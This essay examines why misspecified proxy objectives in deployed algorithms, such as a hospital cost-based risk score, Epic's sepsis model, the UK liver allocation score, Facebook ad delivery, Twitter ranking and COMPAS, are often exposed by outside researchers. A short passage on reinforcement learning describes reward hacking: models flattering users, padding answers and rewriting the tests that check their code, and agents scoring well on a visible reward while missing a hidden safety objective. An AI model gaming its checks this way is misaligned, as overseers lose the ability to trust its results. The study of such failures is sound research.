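# Why harmful proxy objectives are so often found by outsiders rather than developers

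## What a proxy objective is and what it means to find one

Hospitals across the United States used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, and did so well enough, but the care programs needed to know who was ill. In 2019, researchers outside the firm that built the algorithm showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues), traced the harm to the difference between predicted cost and illness.

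Outsiders have exposed faults in many other fields. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists online advertising, tenant screening, child welfare, criminal justice and hiring among the areas where regulators, academics, journalists or law firms brought biased or harmful systems to light. Not all of those systems were optimizing the wrong quantity, and the paper did not count the faults developers caught themselves. Still, the pattern seems odd, because a developer has the code, the training data and the people who chose the objective, and can run any test before release, while an outsider usually has none of that. Either outsiders have some advantage that makes up for this, or developers don't look, look in the wrong way, or keep quiet about what they see.

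### Targets and proxies

The target of a system is what its makers or users want it to achieve, such as finding the sickest patients. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that developers train or tune the system on instead, such as medical spending. A predictive model learns from past records to forecast some variable, so choosing its proxy means choosing which recorded variable it will learn to predict. This is called label choice. A misspecified objective is a proxy that differs from the target in a way that matters once the system optimizes it.

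Developers seldom train on the target itself, mostly because nobody has recorded it. A hospital database has no column for health need. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who built their labels from whatever data they already had because nobody can directly observe things like a patient's need for care or the authenticity of a student's writing. Even a target that sounds like a plain fact can be missing from the records. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes an attempt to predict strokes using data that contained billing codes for stroke rather than strokes themselves. The model largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

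Other targets take too long to observe. A company can count clicks today, but a loss of users' trust may take years to appear. Some targets are also too expensive to measure. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, developers train language models against a stand-in for human judgment partly because real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

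Wang and colleagues also offer a formal test, in which T(x, y) is the true worth of an output y given a request x, and P(x, y) is the score that training uses. The objective is misspecified whenever P does not rank outputs in the same order as T. For instance, a grader that checks only the final answer might give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same P. Nearly every proxy fails this test if it is applied strictly, because some pair of outputs will be in the wrong order, so the working definition needs its clause about mattering.

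A proxy's errors often fall more heavily on some people than on others, and such errors tend to matter more than random ones. If spending were need plus random noise, the errors would affect everyone alike and mostly average out. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives the example of arrest used as a proxy for offending, where research suggests that the gap between the two is not random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. One likely reason is that the usual accuracy check compares the model's predictions with the proxy, so it doesn't reveal errors in the proxy itself.

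### Goodhart's law

A proxy can be bad from the start, or it can work well until people start aiming at it. The second problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation through monetary measures that had been stably related to it, and in most cases the relationship broke down. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Her "target" is the proxy objective in the vocabulary above.) Thomas and Uminsky give the example of English hospitals in the 2000s, which had to meet waiting-time targets in their emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients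 were seen within four hours, but when patients were surveyed, 69% said they had been.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. The simplest can occur without any misbehavior. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus random error. Choosing the cases with the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If G and the error both follow a bell curve of the same width, a case that scores ten points above average on M will, on average, be only five points above average on G. This happens with any inexact measure, but the loss is mild because a higher M still means a higher G on average. The other three mechanisms can do more damage. Hard optimization can push a system into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, an intervention can break the causal link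 between them, and other people can game the measure, as the English hospitals did.

How bad the result gets depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails (occasional very large errors) favor harm. Their proof assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed, but they construct a case with a heavy-tailed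 discrepancy in which over-optimization occurs. A developer who tests on ordinary cases will therefore see few of the large errors that determine whether optimizing the measure harms the goal.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. The corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which the model earns reward or a high score by a method its trainers did not intend. It may pad its answers, flatter the user or rewrite the tests meant to check its code. Wang and colleagues describe a typical course in which a high proxy score goes along with real quality early in training, but the two diverge under stronger optimization. A check that a model passed in March may therefore be weak evidence about the same model after more training in June.

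Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models in small text-based worlds that had both a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Models scored high on the first and fell short on the second, and further training on the visible reward widened the gap. The researchers could measure the gap because they had specified both scores. Outside a laboratory, nobody has the hidden score. To find a misspecified objective, someone has to obtain a second measure that is closer to the target than the proxy is, and compare the two. For example, they might compare diagnoses with spending, or a survey of patients with the official waiting times. Whether outsiders or developers find the problem depends largely on who has the second measure and who thinks of using it.

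### Noticing, confirming, acting, publishing

The word "found" loosely covers four steps. Someone notices that a system's results look wrong. Someone confirms that the proxy is the cause, rather than a bug or bad data. Someone changes the objective or withdraws the system. And someone makes the fault public. These steps can be taken by four different people, years apart, and their order can vary.

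*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and organizations that audit algorithms, mentions two cases in which insiders and outsiders did different parts of the work. At Amazon, an internal review found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and the company abandoned it; the public learned of this from the news in 2018. At Twitter, users noticed bias in the way the site cropped photographs, and the company then released the code and offered cash prizes to anyone who could demonstrate harm. With the hospital algorithm, outsiders led until the manufacturer replicated their result and began working with them on a fix. Counting these cases as one win for insiders and two for outsiders would hide how the work was divided. It would also miss every fault that a developer noticed, confirmed and repaired without making it public.

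### Who counts as an outsider

An insider is someone employed by the organization that builds the system. An outsider is anyone else who examines it, including customers, academics, journalists, users and regulators.

An audit compares a system's performance with some stated expectation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* distinguishes three kinds: the developer carries out a first-party audit, a contractor it hires carries out a second-party audit, and a body independent of it carries out a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues use the terms differently. For them, the second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying, and a third party may be someone the company engaged. As an example of a third-party audit, they give the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility,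 to carry out. Under the first definition, that is a second-party audit. Raji and colleagues admit that the terms are uncertain, and add that the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "third-party audit" in a press release unless they know who paid for the audit and who controlled its publication.

An auditor's level of access matters as much as who employs them. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity inside the model as it runs, and train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for the levels in between and adds outside-the-box access, which covers source code,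 documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. This last category may be the most useful for finding a misspecified objective, because a team writes its choice of label in a design document or a training script, and an auditor could study the weights for a long time without learning why the team made that choice.

Sources disagree on whether white-box access includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as typically excluded. The latter also argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This is compatible with the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough. Most third-party evaluations of AI models still have only black-box access.

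Several kinds of people fit the insider–outsider line badly:

- A customer is an outsider with a contract and, often, with data on results that the developer has never seen. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the algorithm's manufacturer until they had finished, but they worked with a large hospital and its patient records.
- A former employee is outside the payroll but carries inside knowledge. Guillaume Chaslot worked as an engineer at Google and YouTube before founding AlgoTransparency, a group that monitors YouTube's recommendations. A case like this is weak evidence that outsiders see what insiders cannot, and somewhat better evidence that people speak more freely after they leave.
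- A contractor may do honest work and still depend on the client. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for an audit, some of its employees were co-authors, and the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit", which drew an open letter of protest from other researchers.
- An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access like an employee's, and so has an insider's view without an insider's employer.

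### Five explanations

Why, then, do outsiders figure so largely in the known cases? There are five candidate explanations.

1. Access: the data that would expose the fault, such as what later happened to the patients, sit with customers, users or public agencies and not with the developer.
2. Incentives: a developer that looks for a fault of this kind, or admits to one, risks delay, expense and embarrassment, whereas an academic or a journalist gains by finding it.
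3. Blind spots: people who built a system together share the assumptions that went into it, and no one on the team asks whether the proxy is the right one.
4. Methods: developers do test their systems, but they test them against the proxy, and a misspecified objective passes.
5. Selective publicity: developers catch many such faults and fix them without telling anyone, which leaves a public record made up mostly of what outsiders caught.

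Most of these explanations already have advocates. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites groupthink and commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, but it argues for more auditing, so one would expect it to stress what goes wrong without it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that companies do not typically disclose the results of first-party audits. The selective publicity explanation requires this to be true, but it does not show that those audits found much.

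More than one explanation can apply to a single case, but each implies something different about the developer's staff. If the explanation is access, the staff could not have known about the fault. If it is blind spots or methods, they could have known but didn't. If it is incentives, they either avoided looking or knew and held back. If it is selective publicity, they knew and dealt with it. Even a thorough outside audit usually can't determine which explanation is correct. It can establish which data and which test were enough to expose the fault, which helps in assessing the explanations based on access and methods.

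Leaked documents and official inquiries come closer to showing what staff knew and what managers did about it, so they suit questions about incentives, although people leak scandals more readily than evidence of routine competence. Interviews can reveal a team's assumptions and the tests it relies on, as far as people are willing to admit them. Dated incidents can show who noticed a fault first, if both developers and outsiders kept records. In an experiment, researchers can give auditors different levels of access and compare what they find, but these auditors have no product to ship, so the experiment can't test incentives inside a company. To test whether selective publicity explains the pattern, researchers need a count that includes the faults developers caught themselves, and developers hold most of that data.

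## Audits of medical algorithms by researchers with patient records

A hospital that buys a prediction algorithm also keeps records of what happened to its patients, and those records can provide the second measure an audit needs. This is partly why some of the most detailed evidence about misspecified objectives comes from medicine.

### The hospital risk score

Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that predicts patients' costs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm ranks patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors,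 who considered whether to enroll them.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see the insurance claims used by the algorithm (which left out race) and the scores it produced. They also knew its exact objective, total medical spending in the year after those claims, and had separate evidence about health, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Few outsiders get all of this, so most may be able to show that a system treats two groups differently but can only guess at the reason. These researchers could test the reason without needing the coefficients inside the model.

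They mainly compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts are an imperfect measure because people who see doctors less often probably receive fewer diagnoses, but laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. Using earlier clinical studies, the researchers estimated that the difference in blood pressure corresponded to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar control to a 30% difference.

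The researchers then simulated a program with no such gap. They took a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures how far the algorithm's ranking departs from a ranking by illness, but it overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the swaps use illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm has to predict.

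Doctors made most of the enrollment decisions but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9%.

### Why the developer's own test passed

The algorithm was built to predict spending, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the predictions against actual spending, even separately for each race, would have found almost nothing wrong.

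Suppose that patients in group A generate an average of $2,000 of spending per illness, while patients in group B, who have more trouble getting care, generate $1,400. An algorithm predicts that certain patients in each group will cost $7,000, and they do. Checking the predictions against actual costs would reveal no error, even though these patients have an average of 3.5 illnesses in group A and 5 in group B. If $7,000 is the cutoff for extra care, a typical patient with four illnesses qualifies in group A, at $8,000, but not in group B, at $5,600.

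In symbols, let R be the score and G the patient's group, with P and T again standing for the proxy objective and the target. The developer's test confirms that, for every score r,

E[P | R = r, G = A] = E[P | R = r, G = B].

In words, patients with equal scores have equal expected spending in both groups. A fair ranking by need requires something else:

E[T | R = r, G = A] = E[T | R = r, G = B].

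The first equation does not imply the second. In the example, P = kT, where k is the spending per illness, so the expected number of illnesses at any score is the expected spending divided by k. Two groups with equal expected spending therefore have equal expected illness only if k is the same in both.

Other tests of the developer's data on scores, spending and group have the same problem, because the data do not include T. If group B also generated $2,000 in spending per illness, while all scores and spending stayed the same, a score of $7,000 would mean 3.5 illnesses in both groups and the harm would be gone. Every test that uses only scores, spending and group would give the same result in either case, so a developer could not use one to determine whether the harm exists. A better model would not help, because even a perfect predictor of spending would preserve the entire gap.

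In the real data, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, such as difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and doctors' own biases. They also note that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care for the same need.

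The Society of Actuaries, an independent professional body, had made the same mistake as the developer. It compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Outside evaluators who measure accuracy against the developer's label will miss the problems with that label.

### Changing the label

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers used the hospital's data to train three algorithms of their own that differed only in what they predicted. The results below are for the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

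| Label the algorithm learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospitalizations) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A team could defend any of the three labels, and the predictions are highly correlated. The algorithms differ by a few percentage points on the two performance measures, but the share of Black patients almost doubles between the first and the last.

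Predicting total cost made some sense because the programs exist partly to save money and spending data are easy to use. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. But care programs save money by preventing medical crises, and they tend to raise spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital trying only to save money might therefore have done better to predict avoidable costs.

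The manufacturer replicated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data set. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

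The manufacturer's replication weakens the explanation that outsiders found the problem because they had access to data the developer lacked. The hospital's laboratory results made the finding more convincing, but the manufacturer could reproduce the main result with data it already held. Its staff had either not thought to compare scores with illness, lacked a motive to do so, or made the comparison without disclosing it.

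### The Epic sepsis model

The argument over Epic's sepsis model has lasted much longer than the one over the hospital algorithm, where both sides soon agreed on what had gone wrong. This is because sepsis is hard to define, and it is even harder to determine when it began. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells the software many American hospitals use to keep patient records, built a model that scores each inpatient's risk several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

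Studies of such models usually report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital, which ran the software, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations.

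Singh explained the discrepancy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Singh said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Both figures could therefore be correct, because they measured different things.

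Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered in 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital. They varied only the point at which they stopped counting the model's predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
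| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The problem is called label leakage, meaning that a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. Version 1 took antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score. The model then seemed to predict what the doctor already believed. Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop. The researchers also tested a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its performance fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they restricted it to the period before treatment, because less information is available early in a patient's stay.

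Other hospitals had similar trouble with timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments. Results on overall accuracy varied much more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations of version 1. The top of that range matches Epic's own best figure, so not every outside validation found the model to be poor.

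One of Epic's several replies was that the Michigan researchers had set the alert threshold too low. A higher one "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses", the company said in a statement that appeared in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold might address the complaint about false alarms, but it wouldn't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. Michigan's threshold of six was also within the range of five to eight that Epic itself suggested, according to Kamran and colleagues.

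Epic also told TechTarget, a trade publication, that the model was meant to find "the harder to recognize patients who otherwise might have been missed". If that is the goal, the last row of the table is the relevant test, and the model failed it. After the study by Kamran and colleagues came out, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade magazine, that other organizations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. This third reply is harder to dismiss, because AUC does not measure lives saved, and an alert that adds no new information could still prompt busy staff to act sooner. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which septic patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with the model.

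In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses a different type of model, can be trained on each hospital's own patients, and has a new label, the international consensus definition Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic's own tests of version 2 had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the vendor and the outsiders, who included some critics of version 1, now largely agreed. The label probably caused much of the earlier gap between their results, but Epic changed too many things at once for anyone to be sure.

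False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed in the next 12 hours. The study also left out patients who became septic in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

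A model's measured performance still depends heavily on the evaluator's choices. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters and found an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues kept the definition fixed and changed the unit of analysis. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

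Even with the new label, a patient in these studies counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore leaves out cases that were never treated. Those are exactly the patients Epic said it wanted to find, and testing the model on them requires another way to identify sepsis, such as having doctors review the charts by hand.

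### The UK liver score

Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, has used an algorithm called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered most donated livers. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes the aim as finding the patient whose life expectancy a transplant would increase the most. The algorithm estimates how long each patient would survive with and without a transplant, and takes the difference. But it counts survival only over the next five years, so a 30-year-old who might live another forty years with a new liver gets no more credit for those years than a 65-year-old who might live another ten.

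The cap removes most of the priority young patients would gain from living longer after a transplant, but they still lose priority because they tend to survive longer without one. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients. The algorithm predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for older patients and 861 days for younger ones. With a transplant, it predicted nearly equal medians of 1,599 days for older patients and 1,573 for younger ones. Subtracting the medians gives a crude estimate of the benefit, about 1,340 days for an older patient and 710 for a younger one.

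Patients, journalists and academics all helped to reveal this. Patient groups warned of a bias. In March 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to a medical journal by some of the same academics, reported the problem with the score. That November, the *Financial Times* published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who, according to an account reproduced on the blog Super Punch (2024), had learned only by accident that the algorithm existed. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60, according to BBC figures reported by TechInformed.

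NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives. This defense has some substance, because Attia and colleagues also found that death rates evened out across age groups after the scheme began. A five-year horizon is a misspecified objective if the target is to gain as many years of life as possible, but it looks much more reasonable if the target is to stop people dying on the waiting list. Researchers can learn from patient records what the cap does to each age group, but not which target the health service ought to have.

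The health service had tested its work. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes a simulation of who would have received livers under the new score and two alternatives, using patients whose data had not been used to build the models. By spring 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant staff were also investigating "unexpected results" that appeared when they updated the score, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for the organisation's liver advisory group. The investigation led to an agreed change in one of the models. But that work concerned the estimates that feed the score, and better estimates of five-year survival would not reveal a problem with counting only the first five years.

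### What the developers already knew

Researchers usually have to get access to these systems on their own, but sometimes an organization invites them. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide by Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues for organizations that want to check their own algorithms, draws on such work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. The team reported finding biased algorithms throughout the health system. In the first step of their method, an organization writes down what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then compares the two. Organizations that invite an audit are presumably less afraid of the results than most, so it is more likely that they had missed the bias than that they had hidden it. However, the finding is based on the team's experience rather than a survey, and many of these organizations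 were using algorithms that someone else had built.

None of these audits can establish what a developer's staff had noticed before the outsiders arrived. The researchers who audited the hospital algorithm found its manufacturer willing to check their result and fix the fault, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment. They did not report whether anyone at the company had raised the issue before they made contact.

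Epic had used clinicians' interventions to date sepsis, so it must have had records of when they intervened, and could have run something like the test that Kamran and colleagues ran years later. At least one Epic employee also had reason to think about timing, having co-authored a 2019 paper with Bennett, Russell and colleagues. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* tested version 1 of the model in five Colorado hospitals and reported a respectable AUC of 0.73, using billing codes to define sepsis. It also reported that the model typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which often means that someone already suspects sepsis. The paper suggested that this was partly because the model did not run in emergency departments, a plausible explanation that gave readers little reason to suspect the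 label.

Epic told Becker's, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that it had started work on version 2 in February 2021, before the critical Michigan study appeared. If so, its developers may deserve more credit than they get in the usual account, in which the company repaired the fault after outsiders exposed it. The start date doesn't explain why Epic began the work, though, and Epic described the new version simply as an improvement to its software. Epic also left version 1 in service, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using it in August 2025.

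## Audits of platforms and public agencies without the developer's help

A hospital that buys an algorithm can check it against its own patient records. People who want to check Facebook's ad system or a city's fraud score usually have no comparable data, and the organization that runs the system may prefer that they don't. Researchers and journalists have therefore produced or obtained the evidence themselves by buying the product and watching what it did, recruiting its users, and using open-records laws to get data from public agencies.

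### Buying ads to see who gets them

A paid probe is an experiment in which the auditor poses as an ordinary customer. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out which users the company would show them to.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget. Each time Facebook can show someone an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. According to Facebook's documentation, the winner was the ad with the highest "total value", which combined the bid, the rate at which users respond to the ad, and how interesting Facebook expected that user to find it. An ad could therefore win without the highest bid. In effect, the system used predicted engagement as a proxy objective for what advertisers and users want.

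The researchers ran ads at the same time, with the same budget and audience, and changed only the content. Each ad faced rival advertisers competing for the same people, so a large difference in who saw two ads had to come from how Facebook treated their content. Facebook reported how many men and women each ad reached but not their race, so the researchers used location instead. From North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, they built an audience of White voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. They then counted anyone Facebook reported reaching in the first set of areas as White.

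The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The figures for race are less certain than those for gender, because people in one area might be more interested in lumber work than people in another, whatever their race, and the job ads ran with only one arrangement of areas. The researchers ran each housing ad twice, swapping the areas the second time. The estimated share of White users in the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses.

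Facebook might have learned these patterns from the first people who saw each ad, or it might have predicted them in advance. To find out, the researchers took pictures that they expected to appeal mainly to men or mainly to women and made them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image data. The researchers aimed these ads at all adult users in the United States. The audience was about 60% men for the "male" images and about 45% men for the "female" images, much the same as for the visible versions. Users can't react to a picture they can't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

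This is fairly strong evidence that the skew came from an automated prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. Facebook may have been right that fewer women would click on an ad for lumber work. If so, the proxy worked as designed, and the harm came from using it for job ads at all, since men and women should have the same chance to hear about a vacancy. The researchers did not have Facebook's predictions for individual users, so they couldn't check them against what those users did.

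The advertiser's budget also skewed who saw the ads. The same ad reached an audience of more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one, apparently because women are more expensive to advertise to and low-budget ads lose the auctions for them. Some skew would therefore remain even if Facebook stopped predicting engagement.

When the US housing department sued Facebook for discrimination in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part. Within days, a small group of advertisers provided evidence that it did.

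### Asking users what they wanted to see

An advertiser can learn whom an ad reached but not whether those people were glad to see it, so researchers need users' help to find out. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded and temporarily hid the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person. At the same time, the researchers requested from Twitter the ten most recent posts by accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and reported how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

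Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. It worked by that standard, since Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. The survey gave the researchers a second measure, closer to users' own idea of a good feed.

The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

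| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group in posts | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Predicted engagement was thus a passable proxy for what users wanted in general but a poor one for political content. A company that asked users only about their feed as a whole might have seen a slight improvement and investigated no further.

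The researchers also re-ranked each person's posts, about twenty in all, by what that person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed roughly the same. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and could be a poor one if the goal is a less divided public.

The study is good evidence of what Twitter's ranking did to these people's feeds, but weaker evidence that engagement prediction was the cause, because the researchers compared two whole feeds and could not switch off the prediction alone. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). Their feelings right after reading a post may not have lasted.

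### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

Public agencies often have to answer an outsider's request for data, which a company can ignore. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, investigated COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for 18,610 people. The reporters kept the 11,757 scored before trial and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years, which they counted as reoffending. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

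| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that something like the third row was the right test. A medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races, so a judge could interpret it the same way for either.

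In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that COMPAS passed Northpointe's test, and proved that any score that passes it can't also have equal error rates across groups whose rearrest rates differ. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested.

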